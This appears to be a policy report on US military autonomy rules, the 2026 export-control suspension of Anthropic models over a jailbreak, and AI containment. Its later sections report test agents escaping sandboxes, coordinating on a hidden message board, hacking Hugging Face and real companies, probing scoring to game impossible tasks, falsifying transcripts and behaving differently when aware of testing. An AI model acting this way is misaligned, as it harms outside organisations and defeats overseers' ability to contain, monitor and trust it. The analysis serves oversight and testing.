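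Early research is largely outside the senior review too. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it did not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. Formal development usually begins only after engineers have completed a preliminary design, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A laboratory could therefore build and test a prototype before the senior officials considered it.

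Software that recommends targets is harder to classify under the directive. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, says the Pentagon used a lot of AI to plan strikes in the war with Iran. If an officer chooses from a list that the software drew up, the directive treats the officer as having selected the target, even if there were only a few seconds to check it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the directive closer to covering the stage at which the important decisions are now made.

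### A network-defence agent, step by step

Suppose a naval base installs an agent to defend its computer network. The agent watches traffic and cuts off infected machines. When it traces an attack to an outside server, it can break into that server and shut it down without asking anyone. Every night it retrains itself on the day's attacks.

In ordinary language, this agent selects and engages targets without an operator, but the directive classes it as a cyberspace capability and so exempts it from review. The directive therefore doesn't require anyone to test the agent against clever opponents, show that it will stay within limits of time and place, get a senior official's approval, or retest it after it has learned something new. This could matter a good deal, because attackers often route their traffic through other people's machines, and the agent might shut down a hospital's server.

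If the Pentagon deleted the cyber exemption, the testing rules would apply. The base would have to define where the agent could act, and the agent would have to stop or call an operator when it could not keep to those limits. Retesting would be the difficult part. Engineers could test the agent every morning before letting it back on the network, or freeze its learning between tests and accept that it would fall behind the attackers. They could also set limits that its learning cannot alter and test those thoroughly, which seems the most practical choice. Even without the exemption, the senior review might not apply, because the agent's owners could argue that it used only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

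Now suppose the engineers connect the same model to a gun that shoots down drones over the base. The gun is a weapon, so all the testing and retesting rules apply, but it doesn't need senior review if a sailor supervises it and it fires only at incoming drones. If the commander also wants it to fire at people outside the fence, senior officials must approve it before development and again before fielding. They must approve it once more if the nightly training makes its algorithms substantially different from the ones they approved.

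The underlying model could be identical in all of these cases. The amount of scrutiny depends on what the engineers attach to it and what they let it shoot at, and very little on what the model can do. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the NSA labels a commercial model as covered because of its skill at attacking computers. If the base's agent runs on a commercial model, the NSA may have scored that model, but the score would not cover the tools, permissions and nightly training that the base added.

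### How the rules work in practice

In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The exemptions covered most of the autonomous weapons then in use, which were mainly defensive. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. People outside government therefore can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

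Congress has required the Pentagon to tell it more about autonomous weapons. Under the 2024 defence act, the Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must also send the committees a written notice within 30 days of granting a waiver, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*. The notice must be unclassified, describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. The Pentagon can put further details in a classified annex.

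The notice should make it harder to use "urgent military need" as a routine way around the review. But the committees receive it after the waiver has taken effect, and they don't have to make it public. The network-defence agent would not trigger a notice, because the review rule doesn't apply to it and no waiver is needed.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey on how Pentagon AI projects follow the six "responsible AI" principles that the department adopted in 2021. It covered officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The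 office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the principles are not binding. Still, monitoring after deployment is one of the things the senior officials must verify before fielding a weapon, and a project team ought to know whether it will happen.

The armed forces are planning for more autonomy. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and it suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike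 targets by itself. Both may be true, because the official was describing current systems rather than the future ones in the doctrine.

### What NSPM-11 changes

President Trump ordered the directive rewritten in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, three days after Executive Order 14409. The memorandum directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". They must also ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no vendor can switch off a system troops depend on.

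The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Steerability is the ability to influence a system's internal workings so that it pursues its given objectives. In the terms used earlier, steerability is close to alignment, and controllability combines monitoring with the power to intervene. The list does not include containment. Under the definition of controllability, an engineer at the water company who saw the valves open and then closed them would have had a controllable system, even though the water would already have reached three towns. The definition also sets no time limit for the correction to work.

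The rewritten directive must keep autonomous systems within the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, and the Secretary must review it every year. The memorandum does not mention the senior review, the waiver or the cyber exemption, so the Pentagon could keep, tighten or drop any of them. If Secretary Pete Hegseth has already changed the directive, the defence committees should know, even though the public does not.

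The memorandum gave the Pentagon (acting through the Director of the NSA) and the Director of National Intelligence until early October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. White House officials review these methods before any publication, and some may stay classified. The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress funds it. A good range could greatly help test systems like the network-defence agent, because testers could attack the agent, let it learn and watch what it did without risking a real network.

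A separate clause calls for a policy on the use of AI in national security systems. That policy would not be limited to weapons, so it could fill the gap left by the cyber exemption. The memorandum's classified annex could also fill it, but nobody outside government can check what the annex contains.

The memorandum may also have widened that gap. It repealed National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, along with the guidance issued under it. That guidance required agencies to assess the risks of "high-impact" uses of AI, test them and keep people overseeing them. Those uses included malicious software that spreads by itself, or that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that risk unintended behaviour. The requirements were among the few public American rules that directly addressed the danger in the naval base example. No replacement has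 been made public.

### Critics and defenders

A week after the signing, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth that 90 days might be too short to work out how changes to the directive would affect American troops. He warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American forces, hoping the country would expel them. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk, what it would do to prevent friendly fire, and whether the group developing autonomous weapons had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

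In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC argued that the memorandum gives "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy while pushing agencies to adopt AI faster.

The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed the armed forces with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors built autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. This is a serious argument if an opponent's weapons react faster than an American crew can. But if no weapon needed the senior review in its first seven years, the review is unlikely to have caused much of the delay in that period. It may still have discouraged engineers from proposing weapons that would require it.

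The case for the order for yearly reviews is stronger. Before 2026 the Pentagon went more than ten years between full revisions, which is far too slow for AI. Horowitz attributed the 2023 reissue to a rule that directives must be renewed or cancelled every ten years. Some analysts outside government also want an update, though for different reasons from the White House's. CSIS wants the definitions to include targeting software, which would expand the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions rather than starting again. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, credits the memorandum with some strengths but thinks Congress still has work to do.

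### Writing the directive into law

Members of Congress have tried to make the review harder to abandon. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would write the existing process into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that there be records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

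Small Wars Journal probably goes too far in saying that Democratic senator Mark Kelly's amendment, which is behind these provisions, effectively overrides the president's rewrite. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which already allows for weapons that choose their own targets, and the committee encouraged the Pentagon to use them more.

Kelly's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would go further in one respect, by requiring the chief weapons tester to certify any weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision before the Pentagon fields it. This would give a veto to an official whose job is testing. Before certification, an independent team would have to try to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon. But the bill defines the use of force as kinetic, so most of its safeguards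 would not apply to the network-defence agent. The agent's failures would still go into the bill's incident record, which covers all military AI.

The House committee's version leaves more decisions to the Pentagon but covers more kinds of software. It would extend the directive to AI that plans operations, develops targets or recommends attacks. Retired Air Force Lieutenant General Bill Bender told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such tools need congressional oversight, but he worried that lawmakers would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved.

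Another part of the Senate draft could weaken independent testing. It would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers who work alongside the users may understand a weapon better and find faults sooner, but they would answer to a commander whose job is to get it into service. The Pentagon plans to have a similar command running by October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the Secretary can delegate existing powers to it, according to a memo described in Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

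None of these provisions is law yet. In mid-November the House and Senate still had to agree on a final defence act, and they had little time left before Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

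## What happened when the US government restricted a released model?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for every customer within five hours, and the department lifted the controls 18 days later. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The case is therefore the best evidence so far of how officials judge a model when they think they must decide immediately.

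### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners who were looking for flaws in their own software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times about the planned launch on 9 June and officials did not object. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites another source close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

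Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

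Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic got on the Friday. An administration official said officials spent hours early in the day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not describe the threat. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

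The letter left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Lutnick seems to have wanted this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised from the letter that the models would have to come down and called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

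Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported that on 26 June Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and more than 100 approved American institutions. He kept the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5, presumably because anyone could sign up for it. By 27 June, other agencies had cleared Fable 5 but the Pentagon and the NSA had not, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

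Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some earlier users of Mythos 5 didn't regain access immediately. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, although it no longer needed a licence.

### Who supplied the evidence, and who checked it

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Amazon had a financial reason not to exaggerate, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities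 of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

According to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official said the administration ran Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". This could mean that NSA staff reproduced the jailbreak and compared the results with other models, or only that they read Amazon's report and found it credible. The NSA was also already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

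Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was CAISI's job. His answer doesn't establish that CAISI tested the jailbreak before the letter went out. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention, but the account doesn't include a date. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter arrived on Friday afternoon, so if that conversation prompted the tests and they were finished before the order, they took about a day at most.

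The administration may have had another reason to act. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Weeks earlier, the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. Anthropic said officials never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

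The concern about China explains why the order covered Mythos 5 better than the jailbreak does. Mythos 5 went only to chosen partners and had fewer safeguards to get around, so a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was a poor reason to restrict it. Doubts about who those partners were would be a much better reason. But fixing Fable 5 would not have settled those doubts, and officials haven't explained publicly what did.

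### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic replied that the findings were minor and that people could get the same results elsewhere. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reports that every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, even Haiku 4.5, one of the company's weaker models. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked what defenders normally ask. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

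This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers didn't extract anything new to attackers, but weaker evidence about what else a similar trick might have extracted. Anthropic itself had called the model behind Fable 5's safeguards too dangerous for general release, and officials could reasonably care more about that model than about the particular flaws in Amazon's report. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. If so, showing that GPT-5.5 could do the same things didn't address the government's main concern.

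Anthropic screens Fable 5's conversations with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and responses. It had deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. The company says the jailbreak got into this margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities beyond it. It also says no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Thousands of hours of testing support the second claim, but Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agentic tasks within days.

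The government's case for acting quickly is that wrongly waiting could do harm that is harder to reverse than wrongly restricting the model. Criminals could have used a serious jailbreak while officials studied it, and nobody can undo an attack on a bank, whereas the company could switch the model back on if the jailbreak proved minor. Officials also say they tried persuasion first. David Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that he refused. Sacks also said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the controls were a reluctant last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. According to the Politico report, Amodei had asked for more time and information.

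This is a strong argument for a pause of a few days, even on thin evidence. It weakens with each further day, because officials then have time to test the claim. The shutdown also harmed security by taking Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to repair their software. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that, in return, officials were asking for safeguards nobody could bypass, which many experts think no developer can provide. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

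Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year. Sacks denied any connection.

### A private letter with immediate effect

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once. Officials don't have to publish a draft rule, invite comments or announce their reasons, because they are notifying one company rather than making a rule for everyone. They have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. Secrecy makes sense for those sales, since a public notice could warn a suspect buyer or reveal how officials knew about it, but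 it makes less sense for a product with millions of users, who notice when it disappears.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters don't require their formal sign-off. He confirmed that this letter had no interagency review.

According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick didn't say why the restrictions were necessary. The legal grounds he cited were a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. It is also not obvious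 why a rule about certain countries should cover a Canadian or a Korean.

Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on machines the company controls. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau issued opinions that remote access to software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

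Rozenshtein considers the government's position at least plausible. The export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might qualify. But he notes that a ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which was the fact in dispute.

Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. The export rules also allow appeals against many of the bureau's decisions, but these go to Kessler, whose superior had signed this letter. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the general statute under which courts review agency actions, so a company that sued would probably have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June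 but dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on the order.

### What changed before the withdrawal

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. After the order, two technical bodies, CAISI and the NSA, judged the company's first changes inadequate and it had to make more, according to the US official who spoke to Axios.

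CAISI's conclusions are hard to interpret. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That can be consistent with the official's account, because strong safeguards can still have a flaw. But if CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the case for keeping Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks looks weak. CAISI could settle the matter by publishing its results, but officials had told it to stop publishing them, so the public knows CAISI's opinion only from the company it was testing and an unnamed official.

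Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards for current and future releases. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion LegalTech, notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The promise about future releases covers much more than repairing one jailbreak, and the episode could influence other developers. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

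CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA set up a standing process for such reports. Their staff would reproduce a jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and judge how many kinds of request it works for, whether it works in long agentic tasks, how dangerous the results are and how many people could use it. Trying Amazon's jailbreak on other models would have tested Anthropic's main objection directly, perhaps within days. Anthropic is drafting a scale with similar criteria with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the draft scale for what it adds to an attacker's abilities. It might score higher for ease of use, since it seems to have required little more than a request to fix some code.

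### What Congress asked

The order showed that the government can end public access to a model in an evening if the model is hosted, meaning that customers use it on machines the developer controls. This depended on Anthropic obeying the order and controlling the weights.

Members of Congress had trouble finding out whether the decision was a good one. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter asking for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the bodies that had prepared them (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026). They also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and whether it had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control.

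In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They wanted the government to stay involved, noting that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into another company's network. But they argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models.

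Besides asking about independent experts and appeals, the senators asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and whether a company would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and a deadline for the decision. They also asked what law allows officials to request changes informally when an export control may follow, and who keeps a record of those requests. The senators' deadline passed in early September, and neither they nor the administration appears to have published an answer.

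## Can anyone know in advance that a system will stay contained?

Nobody can be certain in advance that a capable AI agent will stay contained. A judge can at most have a good argument that depends on four premises: the tests revealed what the system can do, the system will behave in use as it did in the tests, the barriers will hold against a system with those abilities, and nothing relevant will change while the approval lasts.

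In theory, a judge needn't assume anything about how an agent will behave if it is disconnected from other machines. Even the saboteur's agent at the water company was harmless on a disconnected bench. But most useful agents need some connection, and any connection is a possible way out, so judges also rely on the agent not looking for one. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both learned that test environments they had trusted had failed to contain the systems inside them.

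### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. It switched off the safeguards used in its products and relied on the sandbox. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

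The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and each agent was supposed to work alone. But agents needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that supplied it. The company assumed that agents could not use this service to reach the internet or one another, but they could do both.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents left notes for one another on the service, and an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to the ExploitGym tests, but the people on call advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage, and engineers found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*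 (2026), the leaders handling the outage did not realise how significant the agents' messages were.

The agents were online and exchanging messages again by 8 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. About 1,200 found the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

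The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the platform announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the platform the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It investigated its own agents only after another alert, on 19 July, and on 20 July it linked them to the break-in. By then, the agents had had access to the internet, on and off, for twelve days.

Hugging Face suffered the most harm. Agents ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a customer's account at a second company, which OpenAI has not named, and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

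Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject those answers. OpenAI had never added that check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

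The investigators also found small falsifications by agents in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors relied on. Both findings could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record, but outsiders who have only the transcripts would need to read them with care.

The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine the warnings in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own computers.

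### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The search missed the set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January.

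Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran in about an hour, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

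Anthropic's mistake was simpler than OpenAI's. Because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests, nobody checked that the machines were offline. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a House Democrat, wrote that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's systems would have caught the incidents. That criticism seems fair, since Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

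Anthropic first based its explanation on Claude's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers then replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points, changing the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

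A sealed sandbox would probably have prevented all four incidents, but not another that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the internet for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Drawing out what a system can do

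A test can show that a system has an ability, but a system that fails may still have it. The testers may have given it too little time or poor tools, or it may have held back. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could time harmful acts to avoid detection, it didn't draw out the model's abilities well enough to trust the result. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, would proceed as if future models could time harmful acts this way. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

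Containment is harder to predict for groups of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. Even thorough tests of each agent alone would have underestimated what the group could do.

Testers can narrow the gap by removing the safeguards, training the model on the task itself, letting agents cooperate, and allowing far more computing time than a user would pay for. The judge can then require barriers built for a system clearly more capable than the one tested. Choosing that margin is partly guesswork, because abilities may jump suddenly as models grow. In OpenAI's tests, agents were more likely to join the message board the more reasoning they were allowed, so a test with less computing time might have revealed very little.

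### Behaviour in tests and in use

Even when testers know what a system can do, its behaviour may depend on details of the setting. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of the commercial ChatGPT product. That is reassuring for customers, but it also means the models' good behaviour in the product was a poor guide to their behaviour in the laboratory.

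A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 could behave as badly as it did. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. In one that Anthropic built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

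The 30% figure is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might stop if the targets were real, or they might explain away the evidence as Mythos 5 had done. The most direct test would be to give them real targets, which could hurt someone.

Testers can do more than stage a single exercise. They can replay records of real work and change one detail at a time, as Anthropic did, and they can compare what a model writes with its internal activity. For Mythos 5, the internal evidence weakly suggested that the model's writing was sometimes more confident than its internal state. Replays look like real use because they come from it. But ordinary work rarely contains the unusual situations in which a containment failure is most likely, so testers would need very many records.

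### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system escapes in a fraction *p* of its runs, and each run is independent. The chance of seeing no escape in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest escape rate still plausible after *n* runs without an escape, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

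After 300 trials without an escape, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the system escapes in fewer than 1% of runs. A 1% rate would be far too high for a system in regular use, since it would produce about ten escapes in 1,000 runs. To keep the chance of any escape in 1,000 runs below 1%, the rate must be below about 1 in 100,000 per run. Showing that with the same confidence takes about 300,000 trials without an escape.

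| Clean trials | Highest plausible escape rate per run | Chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

A thousand runs is also a small number for a large developer. To keep the total risk below 1% across 30,000 agents, OpenAI would have needed about 9 million trials without an escape. A single escape during testing would have raised that number by more than half.

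Testers can easily miss a rare failure. In Anthropic's records, 6 of 141,006 runs involved a failure, or about 1 in 23,500. If every run had carried that same risk, a tester who tried 300 would have had about a 99% chance of seeing no failures, and would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Four of the six runs came from one exercise and attacked the same company, so the risk was not spread evenly and the assumption of independence fails. A thousand trials of a model in one sandbox still test only one sandbox configuration. At OpenAI the failures were even more closely linked, because agents that found a way out told the others.

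The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every failure. If reviewers catch only half of them, the tester needs twice as many clean trials. Anthropic's first search missed an incident. The company then ran a broader search of about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four it knew about.

Most importantly, the trials have to resemble actual use. Three hundred thousand clean runs on solvable tasks would be little evidence of how a model behaves when it faces an impossible one. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, each of these tasks came up more than forty times as often as each of the others.

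Testers can take advantage of this by concentrating on the conditions where failure is most likely. OpenAI would probably have learned more from a few thousand runs on impossible tasks, with plenty of computing time, than from a million ordinary runs. But testers have to guess which conditions are dangerous, and OpenAI worked out the role of its impossible tasks only after the attack. This kind of testing is very good at finding faults, but a clean result doesn't give a reliable failure rate for ordinary use.

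### Whether the barriers hold

An agent needs only one way out of a sandbox, so its builders have to close all of them. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws, so checking the sandbox against a list of known weaknesses would not have been enough. If human experts search for flaws and find none, that result is less reassuring the more skilled the model is at finding them.

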